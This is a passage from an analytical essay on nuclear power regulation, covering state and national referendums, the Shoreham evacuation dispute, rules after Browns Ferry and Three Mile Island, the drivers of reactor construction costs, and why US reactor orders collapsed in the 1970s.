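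Voters made some of these rules. Montana rejected a nuclear measure in 1976 but approved another in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island. Its law, as Lovell describes it, repeated much of Proposition 15. It required unlimited compensation, proven safety systems, and no reasonable chance of waste escaping, even through an act of God. A developer also had to post a bond worth at least 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost to pay for dismantling it, and the state's voters had to approve each plant. Hawaii's voters also approved a constitutional restriction in 1978. Neither state had a nuclear power plant, so the restrictions didn't eliminate any existing jobs or electricity supply.

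Voters were far more cautious where a plant was already running. Maine held three referendums in the 1980s that could have closed its only reactor, and voters kept it open each time. But Sacramento voters closed the city's Rancho Seco plant in 1989. According to the Senate committee's analysis, the plant's troubled history had made it unreliable and expensive. This was about as precise as a yes-or-no vote can be, because voters were judging a single plant on its record.

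### Two national votes

Austria voted on a single plant, a finished reactor at Zwentendorf on the Danube that Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted to start. In the early 1970s, more than half the region's residents favoured the plant and over 30 per cent were indifferent, according to Bayer's study of the controversy, *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*. Protest spread across the country from 1975. In late 1976 the government organised public meetings to make the case for nuclear power, but opponents filled the halls and used the meetings to recruit.

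Kreisky wanted the opposition People's Party to share responsibility for starting the plant. When it would not, he called a referendum. He then hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave opposition supporters a second reason to vote no. *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, from the country's museum of contemporary history (hdgö), describes People's Party members becoming especially active against the plant after that. On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent voted against starting Zwentendorf, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes, and it never operated. The plant cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, including years of maintenance and the eventual liquidation, according to *After the referendum*, a history on the plant's website.

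The vote covered one reactor and was nearly tied, yet within weeks parliament banned the use of nuclear power anywhere in Austria. After the vote, Kreisky's government kept looking for a way to start the plant. Bayer argues that the dispute continued until Chernobyl, and that the parties and interest groups did more than the protest movement to create the country's later consensus against nuclear power.

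Italians voted on nuclear power in November 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl. Under their constitution a referendum of this kind can only repeal a law, so the three nuclear questions were narrow. About 80 per cent voted to abolish the government's power to choose a reactor site when local councils would not, and about the same share voted to abolish payments to towns that accepted nuclear or coal plants. About 72 per cent voted to stop allowing the state electricity company to take part in nuclear projects abroad.

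Italy's government halted new construction for five years, abandoned a half-built plant at Montalto di Castro, and by 1990 had closed all the country's remaining reactors, although the vote had not required anyone to close a reactor. The government was probably right about the public mood. But politicians in Italy, as in Austria, turned a limited decision by voters into a general ban.

### Shoreham

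At New York's Shoreham plant, a fairly precise rule had a very blunt effect. Officials had been badly prepared to evacuate people during the accident at Three Mile Island. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, a group of a few thousand, but about 144,000 people left. In August 1980 the NRC made emergency planning a condition of a reactor's licence. State and local plans had to cover the area within about ten miles and be tested in drills, and the NRC had to find "reasonable assurance" that people could be protected.

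The rule addressed a specific weakness the accident had exposed. It also depended on help from local governments, which had no authority over reactor safety and had never had to consent to a plant.

The Long Island Lighting Company was then finishing Shoreham, a reactor on the north shore of Long Island, in Suffolk County. The island is long and narrow, and anyone leaving by road has to go through New York City. In February 1983 the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that no emergency plan could protect residents in a serious accident, and stopped taking part in the planning. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic, but state courts ruled that a private company had no right to use police powers. The NRC let the company test the reactor, but only at up to 5 per cent of full power.

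In 1987 the NRC changed the rule to assume that officials who refused to plan would still do their best in a real emergency. This helped Seabrook, in New Hampshire, which received a full licence in 1990 even though neighbouring Massachusetts had refused to cooperate. Shoreham got its full-power licence in April 1989, but the company had already agreed to give the plant up. New York State took it over for one dollar to dismantle it, and let the company recover much of its investment through higher electricity bills. A separate restriction on new reactors still covers most of Long Island, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, an industry list of state laws.

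Shoreham cost about $5.5 billion and never sold any significant amount of power. The evacuation dispute did not cause most of that cost. The company's first estimate, made in the 1960s for a smaller reactor, was under $100 million. The project was already years late and billions over budget when the county withdrew. State regulators found in 1985 that the company had wasted about $1.4 billion through bad management. The dispute did add years of interest, and it kept a finished plant from supplying power.

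Suffolk County had a reasonable point about the roads. A ruling that Shoreham was on a bad site would have been a targeted restriction, though it should have come before construction began. But the county used its refusal to stop the plant, not to get a better plan. For several years the refusal worked much like California's condition on waste, because in both cases the utility could comply only if another government chose to act.

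### The targeted rules

Several rules from the same years each targeted a known fault. On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were using a candle to look for air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall, and the flame set fire to foam packed around the cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including those that controlled the emergency cooling of one reactor. Operators used pumps intended for other purposes to keep the core covered with water, and no radiation escaped.

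Plants had backup safety systems so that a single failure would not disable both a main system and its backup. At Browns Ferry the cables for some main and backup systems ran close together, so one fire could destroy them all. The NRC began writing new guidance the next year and negotiated with utilities plant by plant. When it could not settle some disagreements, it issued a binding rule in November 1980. The rule required that at least one set of the equipment needed to shut a reactor down safely survive a fire. A utility could separate the two sets of cables with a wall that resists fire for three hours. If it installed detectors and sprinklers, it could instead use a one-hour barrier or keep the cables twenty feet apart with nothing flammable in between.

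This rule targeted a specific hazard, but it was still clumsy in places. Its twenty-foot requirement was a round number, and older plants had not been laid out with it in mind. The NRC later granted hundreds of exemptions, and in 2004 it let utilities choose a method based on the fire risks at their own plants instead. The cost of complying with rules like this is a separate question from how well they were targeted.

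The NRC's action plan of May 1980 covered much more, turning the lessons of Three Mile Island into a long list of requirements, many about the people in the control room. Control panels had to show whether a relief valve was actually open or shut, and plants had to install instruments that warned of poor cooling. Every shift needed an adviser with engineering training. *Impacts of the Changing Regulatory Landscape on New Nuclear* (Vondracek, 2020), a master's project at Duke University, lists further requirements for training, sealing the containment building and collecting data on each plant's performance.

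Targeted rules can add up to an unreasonably heavy burden even when each one is sensible, and critics of the regulatory ratchet have this period in mind. But most of the rules prompted by the Three Mile Island accident addressed something that had gone wrong there.

The industry also created its own inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities founded in 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many on loan from other utilities, to examine how a plant is run. It then grades the plant and reports to the company's chief executive, and a poor grade can raise the plant's insurance premium. The industry people Vondracek interviewed described a belief that the public judges all of them by the worst operator. Each company therefore had a financial reason to care about other companies' mistakes. However, INPO does not publish its grades, so outsiders have to trust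 a private body to police its own members, much as they once had to trust the AEC.

### Who made which rules

The main measures sort as follows. The table includes the AEC's 1973 criteria for emergency cooling because they came out of the same fight.

| Measure | Date | Venue | What it restricted | Broad or targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling criteria | 1973 | AEC | Fuel temperature and cooling design | Targeted |
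| California waste laws | 1976 | State legislature | All new plants | Broad |
| Proposition 15 (defeated) | 1976 | State referendum | New and existing plants | Broad |
| Montana's conditions | 1978 | State referendum | All new plants | Broad |
| Zwentendorf vote | 1978 | National referendum | One finished plant | One plant, but no test of its safety |
| Austrian ban | 1978 | Parliament | All nuclear power | Broad |
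| Pause in licensing | 1979–80 | NRC | All new operating licences | Broad, but short |
| INPO | 1979 | Industry | Poor operation, plant by plant | Targeted |
| Three Mile Island action plan | 1980 | NRC | Faults in training, instruments and equipment | Targeted |
| Emergency planning rule | 1980 | NRC | Plants without a workable plan | Targeted, but gave local governments a veto until 1987 |
| Fire protection rule | 1980 | NRC | Layout and protection of safety equipment | Targeted |
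| Italian votes | 1987 | National referendum | Siting powers, payments to towns, projects abroad | Narrow |
| Italian closures | 1987–90 | National government | All nuclear power | Broad |
| Rancho Seco vote | 1989 | Local referendum | One unreliable plant | Targeted |

Voters and elected politicians made most of the broad measures, and specialists made most of the targeted ones. These are only the prominent cases, but a complete count would probably show the same split, since the NRC wrote technical rules every year and legislatures almost never did. Specialists can also favour a broad measure when they do not yet know what went wrong. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for plants of any design until February 1980. President Carter's commission on the accident considered recommending a halt to new construction permits, and dropped the idea only because no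 version won enough votes.

Most of the split seems to come from what each venue could do. The NRC could order a new instrument panel, but California's legislature had no such power, and Italian voters could only repeal a law. Californians rejected the harshest option they were offered, and no state ballot could lawfully have offered them a package of federal safety improvements instead.

Public pressure was also behind many of the targeted rules. Outsiders had forced the hearings that led to the cooling criteria. The action plan and INPO both came within about a year of Three Mile Island, which had filled the news and brought tens of thousands of protesters to Washington. The utilities had good reason to fear what Congress would do if they did nothing. The link to public pressure is weaker for the fire rule. NRC engineers started work on it without any mass protest, although the Union of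 Concerned Scientists petitioned the NRC in 1977 to move faster, and the binding version came only after Three Mile Island.

The effect of publicity is hard to separate from that of the accident, because engineers also learned new things from it. But they could have learned one of the same lessons from the stuck valve in Ohio in 1977, which got little publicity, and the NRC did not require plants to show the true position of such valves until after the accident in Pennsylvania.

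## How did safety regulation raise the cost of reactors?

Reactors that American utilities began building in 1974 and 1975 cost nearly four times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those they began eight years earlier. The averages below come from *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a 1986 study of 75 plants by the US Energy Information Administration. They are overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if its builders could finish it at once and pay no interest.

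| Construction began | Estimate at the start (1982 dollars per kilowatt) | Final cost (1982 dollars per kilowatt) | Planned duration (months) | Actual duration (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 361 | 1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 594 | 1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 2,132 | 74 | 112 |

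Utilities' first estimates were about half the final cost at the start of the period and about a quarter of it by 1974–75. Estimates for the last group of plants look more accurate, but the study excluded any plant due to open after 1986, which removed the slowest projects.

These increases hurt nuclear plants more than they would have hurt gas plants, because uranium is cheap and most of a nuclear plant's cost is construction. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) puts capital at about 80 per cent of the lifetime cost of recent nuclear projects.

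### How the ratchet works

Suppose engineers discover that a broken steam pipe could whip around and smash the pipes next to it, so the regulator requires restraints on such pipes. These are cheap to include in a plant that is still being designed, but a half-built plant may need new supports, stronger walls and new calculations for everything nearby. If someone discovers a fire hazard a few months later, the regulator adds a second requirement to the first, and the half-built plant may have to be changed again.

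Between 1971 and 1978, the number of regulatory guides, which set out acceptable ways to design and build a plant, grew from 21 to 143. That count comes from the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, quoted at length in *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants cheaper construction. Engineering societies added their own standards even faster, often because they anticipated what the regulator would require.

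Critics attribute the ratchet to the way officials are blamed. An official who drops a requirement will be held responsible for any accident that follows, but nobody holds officials responsible when a utility decides not to build a plant and people breathe coal smoke instead.

This account of the incentives is plausible, but many requirements also addressed hazards that designers had missed. According to IFP, designers had not considered earthquakes until the Bodega Bay proposal, and they had no tornado standard until someone applied to build a reactor where tornadoes were common. The growth of the industry also gave regulators a reason to tighten the rules. If each reactor has the same small chance of an accident, 100 reactors will have ten times as many accidents as ten reactors, on average.

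The NRC also relaxed its requirements sometimes, as it did with the exemptions from the fire rule. In 1985 it limited its own power to order backfits, which are new safety requirements imposed on plants already licensed or under construction. Unless a change was necessary for adequate protection of the public, the NRC had to show that the change would improve safety substantially and that the improvement justified the cost. By then most of the plants in the table were finished or nearly finished.

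### Rework and paperwork

IFP uses a pipe that has to pass through a steel beam to show why late changes cost so much. A designer can draw the hole in advance, but once the beam is in place, workers have to cut the hole on site and perhaps reinforce the beam. If the beam can't take a hole, engineers have to reroute the pipe, which may disturb other systems. Meanwhile, other crews stop and wait, on a site that could employ 5,000 construction workers. Because the work might change at any time, contractors would not offer a fixed price. Utilities instead paid whatever the work cost plus a fee, which gave contractors little reason to economise.

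In a 1980 study of nuclear building sites, workers reported losing 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 hours redoing work. Changing rules could contribute to all of these. But missing tools are usually a management failure, and workers lost more time waiting for materials and tools than redoing work.

Quality assurance also raised costs. Federal rules required a documented history for parts that mattered to safety. At Diablo Canyon in California, if two components got in each other's way, workers had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer, wait for a new drawing and get it approved before they could move either one. This took days or weeks, and it happened thousands of times. For each electrical circuit, the company could name the crew that installed the wire and the reel it came from. According to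 one estimate cited by IFP, quality control accounts for 23 per cent of the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete and 41 per cent of the cost of its structural steel. The reinforcing steel itself is the same as in an ordinary building.

The "as low as reasonably achievable" rule required operators to reduce people's radiation exposure below the legal limit wherever they could do so at reasonable cost. Critics object that such a rule has no natural stopping point, because any saving elsewhere makes further reductions look affordable. For releases outside the plant, however, the American rule did have a stopping point. From 1975 the NRC required extra clean-up equipment only if it cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem it prevented (one person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people). The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that the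 danger from low doses has been greatly exaggerated. If so, even $1,000 was too much to pay. None of the main studies of construction cost isolates the rule's effect, so its share of the increase is unknown.

### What delay costs

A utility borrows to build a plant and earns nothing from it until it opens, so interest accumulates. If spending is even and the company pays for each year's work at the end of that year, then:

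total cost = overnight cost × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / (rT)

Here r is the yearly interest rate and T is the number of years of construction. If a plant has an overnight cost of $1 billion and the interest rate is 10 per cent, the total comes to about $1.29 billion over six years and about $1.78 billion over twelve. Doubling the construction time raises the interest from about $290 million to about $780 million, even though the overnight cost is the same.

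The cost of a delay also depends on when it happens. If the company finishes this plant in six years and then waits eighteen months for permission to run it, the wait adds about $200 million. The same wait before construction begins adds very little, because the company has borrowed almost nothing. Shoreham's delay came late, when waiting was expensive. Many of the applicants held up after the Calvert Cliffs ruling had not started building, although some plants were already under construction.

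Roger Pielke Jr., a policy scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, overlooks this difference in the second part of his series *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026). He calculates that each extra year of review before construction adds about $700 million to a $10 billion project at 7 per cent interest, but that would be true only if the company had borrowed the whole $10 billion before it started building.

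The same distinction helps with a disagreement about public hearings. Linda Cohen found little sign that opponents could stall a licence by procedural tricks, but she still concluded in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979) that public participation had a major effect on licensing. The Regulatory Assistance Project (RAP, 2008), which advises utility regulators, counts some 230 construction permits issued in the 1960s and 1970s and no application rejected. It says that hearings delayed only two plants, Shoreham and Seabrook, because construction elsewhere continued while the lawyers argued. Both could be right, since hearings could lengthen the review before construction without delaying many plants on which utilities had already spent heavily.

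Some of the delays came from utilities rather than regulators. In 1974 utilities delayed about 36 per cent of the reactors under construction, mostly by choice, because demand for electricity had slowed and money was short.

Estimates of interest's share of the total cost vary widely, mostly because they treat inflation differently. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) puts it at about 65 per cent for plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from 35 per cent a decade earlier. After removing inflation, the Energy Information Administration attributes only about a quarter of the total cost of those later plants to interest and rising relative prices. A company that borrows at 10 per cent while prices rise by 8 per cent pays only about 2 per cent in real terms. The agency calculated that real interest rates were negative in five of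 the years between 1971 and 1981. The rest of the money went on labour, materials and equipment, so interest alone cannot explain the rise in cost.

### Costs before Three Mile Island

Reactor costs began rising steeply well before the 1979 accident. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) found that the cost per kilowatt of newly opened reactors rose by 136 per cent between 1972 and 1976, while construction prices in general rose by 49 per cent. Montgomery and Quirk estimated that construction prices and interest rates together would have raised the cost of a reactor by about 60 per cent. Something specific to nuclear power had therefore made reactors almost 50 per cent more expensive than they would otherwise have been.

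Montgomery and Quirk give different explanations for the years before and after 1970. Before 1970, they mostly blame bottlenecks. Factories could not deliver pressure vessels on time, skilled workers were scarce, and the AEC had too few staff for the flood of applications. In a 1970 trade magazine survey, labour trouble had delayed 28 plants, licensing 25, late pressure vessels 21 and public opposition 16. Even uncontested applications took longer, averaging 8.7 months for those filed in 1966 and 28.3 months for those filed in 1970, though only three of the 1970 applications were uncontested.

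They argue that the main cause of rising costs after 1970 was new safety and environmental requirements, along with the longer reviews that opponents had helped to bring about. They relied on the industry's history rather than a statistical model because they thought the data were too poor for one. The AEC estimated that safety and environmental changes required between 1971 and 1973 added about $90 per kilowatt to the cost of a plant ordered in 1973. That was roughly 15 per cent of the $580 per kilowatt that utilities then expected such plants to cost.

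Individual requirements could be cheap, even when they dealt with the most serious safety question of the time. In June 1971 the same magazine put the cost of new emergency cooling requirements at $4 million for a typical reactor, little more than 1 per cent of the price of a large plant.

The earliest prices also make the later increase in costs look larger than it was. Between 1962 and 1966, General Electric and Westinghouse sold 13 plants at fixed prices to win customers. AEC estimates suggest that the two companies spent about $2.3 billion on plants they had sold for $1.25 billion. Part of any increase measured from those prices therefore reflects the end of a subsidy from the manufacturers.

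### The half-built plants

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all reactors built worldwide. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of their 2016 paper, costs rose much faster in the United States than elsewhere. Pielke reports their finding that American plants under construction during the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 and finished later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

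Pielke attributes the difference to rework and redesign. These certainly caused some of it, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of the accident. Most of the plants finished after the accident had also been started later, when costs were already higher. Projects that were slow for any reason, including incompetence, were also more likely to be unfinished in 1979 and so to be counted in the expensive group. Pielke's figure of nearly $11,000 per kilowatt for plants finished after the accident is the top of the range, not a typical cost.

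The lessons of Three Mile Island would have been fairly cheap to build into a new plant. IFP estimates that they would have added 10 per cent to the cost of labour and 15 per cent to the cost of materials. That is far less than 2.8 times the cost, which suggests that most of the increase came from making the changes during construction.

The physicist Bernard Cohen called this "regulatory turbulence" in a 1990 book chapter, which a blog reposted as *Costs of nuclear power plants* (2012). He compared 1987 figures for typical American plants and the best ones. Labour, including engineers and managers, cost $1,520 per kilowatt at the typical plant and $660 at the best. On-site supervision cost almost five times as much at the typical plant. Labour for a coal plant cost $520 per kilowatt, not much less than for the best nuclear plants.

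All these builders answered to the same regulator, so the rules alone cannot explain why some spent more than twice as much as others. Cohen argued that changing rules disrupted some projects far more than others. Management must have mattered too. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities which managed their own construction had overnight costs about 35 per cent lower than those which hired an outside manager. Komanoff found the opposite in an earlier sample, but it included only six such plants. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction at the time of the accident, took just six years to finish and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

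Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accept that Three Mile Island raised costs, partly through new regulation. They dispute the conclusion of Lovering and her co-authors that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. They argue that leaving out interest hid the cost of long construction times. They also point out that costs rose from the 1970s in almost every country in the data, and that falling costs among tiny demonstration reactors of the 1950s are little guide to large modern plants. These are good objections, but their complaint that nobody could check the data no longer applies, since the Breakthrough Institute now offers the data for download.

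### The 72 per cent and the 30 per cent

Writers on both sides quote two figures from Eash-Gates and colleagues, and often misread them.

The researchers divided the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compared each account in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. Pielke quotes this figure correctly but describes these costs largely as compliance with new requirements. They also include ordinary management, payroll taxes and insurance, so the figure does not measure the effect of regulation. But the compilers of the underlying database thought regulation caused much of the increase. They cited a growing number of safety rules, constant redesign and rework, managers preoccupied with inspectors, and the resulting low morale.

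By one estimate, regulation caused 30 per cent of the increase in the direct cost of the containment building between 1976 and 2017. IFP misreports this as at least 30 per cent of the cost increase for the whole plant between 1976 and 1988. The containment building accounted for only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, and about 80 per cent of its cost increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse changed to a design with a much thicker steel shell. The estimate also counts only direct interference by inspectors and other safety staff with work on site. It leaves out safety-driven redesign and any loss of morale that regulation caused. It is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the whole plant in the years when costs rose fastest.

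Their work on productivity shows that between 1976 and 1987 the amount of steel nuclear workers installed per hour fell by 40 per cent, and the amount of concrete by 50 per cent. Productivity also fell in the rest of the construction industry, but five to six times more slowly. The sharpest drop in nuclear construction came between 1979 and 1980, just after the accident. That timing is consistent with a sudden burst of new requirements and inspections rather than a general decline in American building.

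Costs did not fall with experience either. The researchers calculated that overnight costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. In three of the four standard reactor designs they followed, the first plant was the cheapest. However, plants with the same reactor often differed in other ways, so this was a poor test of whether building identical plants lowers costs.

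### Plants already running

Three Mile Island also made existing reactors less profitable to run. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, studied monthly records from 116 plants between 1975 and 1993. They assumed that each operator chose when to run, repair or refuel a reactor to earn the most money over time, and inferred the profits that would explain these choices. They estimated that the changes after the accident eliminated more than 90 per cent of owners' expected future profits.

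Refuelling shutdowns lengthened from about 1,500 hours to 2,000, partly because the NRC required more inspections. For a large reactor the extra time cost about $20 million a year in replacement power. Operators responded by planning to refuel every 18 months instead of every 12. The number of staff who trained plant workers grew eightfold between 1979 and 1989. Forced shutdowns became less frequent, though each one lasted longer.

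The 90 per cent does not measure what safety rules cost the country. State utility commissions had also become stricter, and in the 1980s they refused to let companies charge customers for about $14 billion of spending on nuclear plants, compared with $0.7 billion for other plants. This shifted the loss from customers to shareholders. Existing reactors also remained cheap to run. In 1990 the median nuclear plant spent 1.81 cents per kilowatt-hour on fuel, operation and maintenance, compared with 2.25 cents for the median coal plant. With construction included, nuclear power cost 4.69 cents and coal 2.76.

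### France, South Korea and China

Reactor costs rose far less in other countries that had their own safety regulators than in the United States. France built one standard design repeatedly in the late 1970s and early 1980s. According to Pielke, most plants in the series took 65 to 90 months to build, and costs rose only modestly until the country moved to more complex designs. Koomey and colleagues object that the official French figures leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Including that amount raises the total by about 14 per cent, far too little to close the gap with the United States.

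South Korea's costs fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for its first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, to $1,690 for a pair begun in 1997, then rose slightly for larger models. One state-owned company designs, builds and runs the plants, and it repeated a single design. It also supplied the cost figures, which nobody independent has audited. In 2012 a scandal over falsified certificates for parts delayed several reactors, which helps explain why other regulators require so much paperwork.

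China's fall in costs looks even larger. Pielke summarises a 2025 study by Liu, He, Qiu and Kammen of the country's 58 operating reactors. Daya Bay, begun in 1987 with French technology, cost about $5,180 per kilowatt, and the newest Chinese-designed units about $1,300. The second figure seems low. The MIT Climate Portal puts the cost of plants in China, South Korea, India and Russia only at "comfortably under $3,000 per kilowatt". Even so, a reactor at twice Pielke's figure would be cheap by American standards. In the study, the share of parts made in China predicted a plant's cost better than anything else, because Chinese parts cost about half as much as imported ones. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from manufacturing rather than looser safety rules.

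The United States does not seem to have been a completely special case. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) found that costs in seven countries turned from falling to rising in the late 1960s and 1970s. The early fall may reflect the move away from small demonstration plants, but the later rise is harder to dismiss. American regulators alone can't have caused higher costs in Germany or Japan. Larger and more complicated reactors probably contributed to the rise everywhere.

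### How much of the rise was regulation?

The Energy Information Administration tried to measure the effect of regulation directly and could not separate it from the effect of management, but its results allow a rough calculation. With other factors held constant, overnight cost rose by about 9 per cent for each year later that construction began, which would double it over eight years. The agency presumed that this rise reflected rules already in force when construction began, minus any savings from experience. Each extra 1 per cent of construction time went with another 1.2 per cent of cost, so the increase in average duration from 91 to 132 months would add about 55 per cent. Together these effects would produce a threefold increase, compared with the nearly fourfold increase that took place.

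Regulation probably explains most of the cost increase linked to the starting date, though that part includes the effects of anything else that changed from year to year. The part linked to duration reflects backfits as well as bad management, labour disputes and utilities' own decisions to slow down. If regulation caused most of the first part and about half of the second, then regulation, including the rework and confusion it caused, accounts for a little over half of the rise in American overnight costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s plants. Attributing less or more of the two parts to regulation gives estimates from about 40 to 80 per cent.

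Most of this cost came from rules that each addressed a specific hazard, such as those requiring pipe restraints and fire barriers. The rules became so expensive largely because utilities had ordered dozens of large reactors before anyone knew how to make one safe. If the regulator had finished its research on emergency cooling before the orders of 1966 to 1968, it could have required much the same equipment for far less money.

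## Did public opposition stop reactor construction?

American utilities ordered 129 reactors between 1971 and 1974 but only seven in the next two years. After 1978 they ordered no more for over 25 years, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Possible explanations for this halt are higher costs caused by regulation and accidents, slower growth in demand for electricity, high interest rates and organised opposition.

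These causes overlap, because opponents helped bring about some of the new safety rules, and part of the effect of regulation is therefore also an effect of opposition. Dates help separate the causes, since some causes came only after utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

### Orders and cancellations

The figures below come from Montgomery and Quirk, who published them more than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island.

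| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Net orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–68 | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| 1969–70 | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| 1971 | 21 | 1 | 20 |
| 1972 | 38 | 5 | 33 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 | 32 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 | −7 |

Utilities cancelled another eight reactors in 1977.

The boom in reactor orders from 1972 to 1974 is hard to reconcile with the idea that opponents frightened utilities away. It came just after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, and while critics were attacking the AEC over emergency cooling. Montgomery and Quirk attribute it to rising coal prices and new air-quality rules, which made coal plants look expensive or impossible to build in many areas. Orders then fell from 33 to 4 in a single year. Opposition was growing, but most Americans still wanted more reactors in August 1975, and nothing opponents did that year seems big enough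 to explain such a sudden drop.

Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, think that the Three Mile Island accident gets too much of the blame for the decline. They point out that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. By 1978 utilities had cancelled more reactor capacity than they had completed, according to Cooper (2012), in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*.

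Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, reply that the worst cancellations came after the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities had abandoned only three reactors in mid-construction before the accident, but abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. Of the 94 reactors under construction in March 1979, they finished 52 and abandoned 42.

Both counts can be right because they describe different decisions. A utility loses little by cancelling a reactor it hasn't started building, so utilities cancelled those first. By March 1979 they had almost stopped ordering reactors but were still trying to finish most of those they had started. The Three Mile Island accident could still affect whether they finished those reactors and whether anyone ordered new ones later.

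### Demand and money

American electricity use grew by roughly 7 per cent a year from about 1960 until the early 1970s. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to around 3 per cent, according to Koomey and Hultman (2011). Growth of 7 per cent nearly doubles demand in ten years, while growth of 3 per cent raises it by about a third. A utility that planned for 7 per cent growth but saw only 3 per cent therefore needed about a third of the new capacity it had expected.

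Reactors took so long to license and build that utilities had to order them based on such forecasts. Koomey and Hultman quote an industry spokesman who recalled that after the 1973 oil embargo, "Utilities suddenly found that they were overcommitted".

The surplus shows up in the reserve margin, the percentage by which generating capacity exceeds peak demand. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 per cent. The national margin reached 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975, and stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until 1984. Some regions must have had less spare capacity than others, but for about ten years the country as a whole had little need for another large plant of any kind.

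Slow demand can't be the whole explanation, though. Cooper points out that utilities added more fossil-fuel capacity in the 1970s and 1980s than they cancelled in nuclear capacity. If reactors had been cheaper, utilities could have finished more of them and built fewer coal plants. Slow demand explains why utilities needed fewer plants overall, but cost better explains why they cancelled nuclear ones.

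Utilities worried more about the cost of new reactors than the cost of existing ones. By Montgomery and Quirk's figures, reactors that opened in 1973 produced electricity for about 1.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1974, including construction costs, compared with 1.84 cents for coal plants of the same age. But the average estimated construction cost of a newly ordered reactor rose from about $200 per kilowatt of capacity in 1970 to almost $700 in 1975.

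High interest rates came too late to have started the collapse in reactor orders. They peaked at around 20 per cent in about 1980, when utilities had already stopped ordering. When orders collapsed in 1974 and 1975, inflation was higher than the interest rate that the safest companies paid. High rates could much better explain why utilities abandoned half-built reactors in the early 1980s, because those utilities already owed a great deal of money.

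But utilities were short of cash before interest rates peaked. Their costs were rising, and they needed permission from state commissions to raise their prices. In March 1973 a Georgia utility postponed two reactors after failing to get a rate increase. Such money troubles, combined with the slump in demand, are the most likely reason orders collapsed when they did.

### What did Three Mile Island change?

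Poberejsky and Gex tried to estimate how many reactors the United States would have had without the accident. They used synthetic control, a method that compares a country with a weighted average of other countries. They chose the weights so that the average matched the American reactor count as closely as possible up to 1979, then treated any later gap between the two as the effect of the accident.

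In 1980 the real count was 119 reactors and the twin's was 116. By 2000 the counts were 105 and 225, and by 2020 they were 96 and 284. Poberejsky and Gex conclude that the accident prevented about 200 reactors.

This estimate is almost certainly far too high. It leaves Belgium, Spain and Sweden out of the comparison group because they also cut back construction. That is the right choice if the accident in Pennsylvania caused them to cut back. But if they did so because of cost or slow demand, leaving them out removes the best evidence of what might have happened in America without the accident. The comparison then relies on countries that kept building, such as France, Japan and the Soviet Union, which almost guarantees a large gap between America and the comparison group.

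The paper's reactor count also lags behind orders. The count for 1970 is 78, when only 15 reactors were operating, so it must include reactors under construction. A reactor ordered in 1973 might not enter such a count until 1976 or later, because the utility first needed a permit. The count therefore kept rising for several years after orders collapsed, and the method attributes the halt to the accident even though utilities had begun it in 1975. The twin also didn't match the count closely in some years before the accident. In 1970 it had only 49 reactors, compared with 78 in the count.

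Poberejsky and Gex argue that investors cannot simply have lost interest, because many reactors were under construction in 1979 and utilities went on to finish more than half of them. But a company may well finish a plant it has half paid for without wanting to start another. The NRC issued no construction permits between 1979 and 2012, which Poberejsky and Gex describe as a moratorium. But the NRC can only give permits to companies that want them, and utilities ordered no reactors for decades after 1978.

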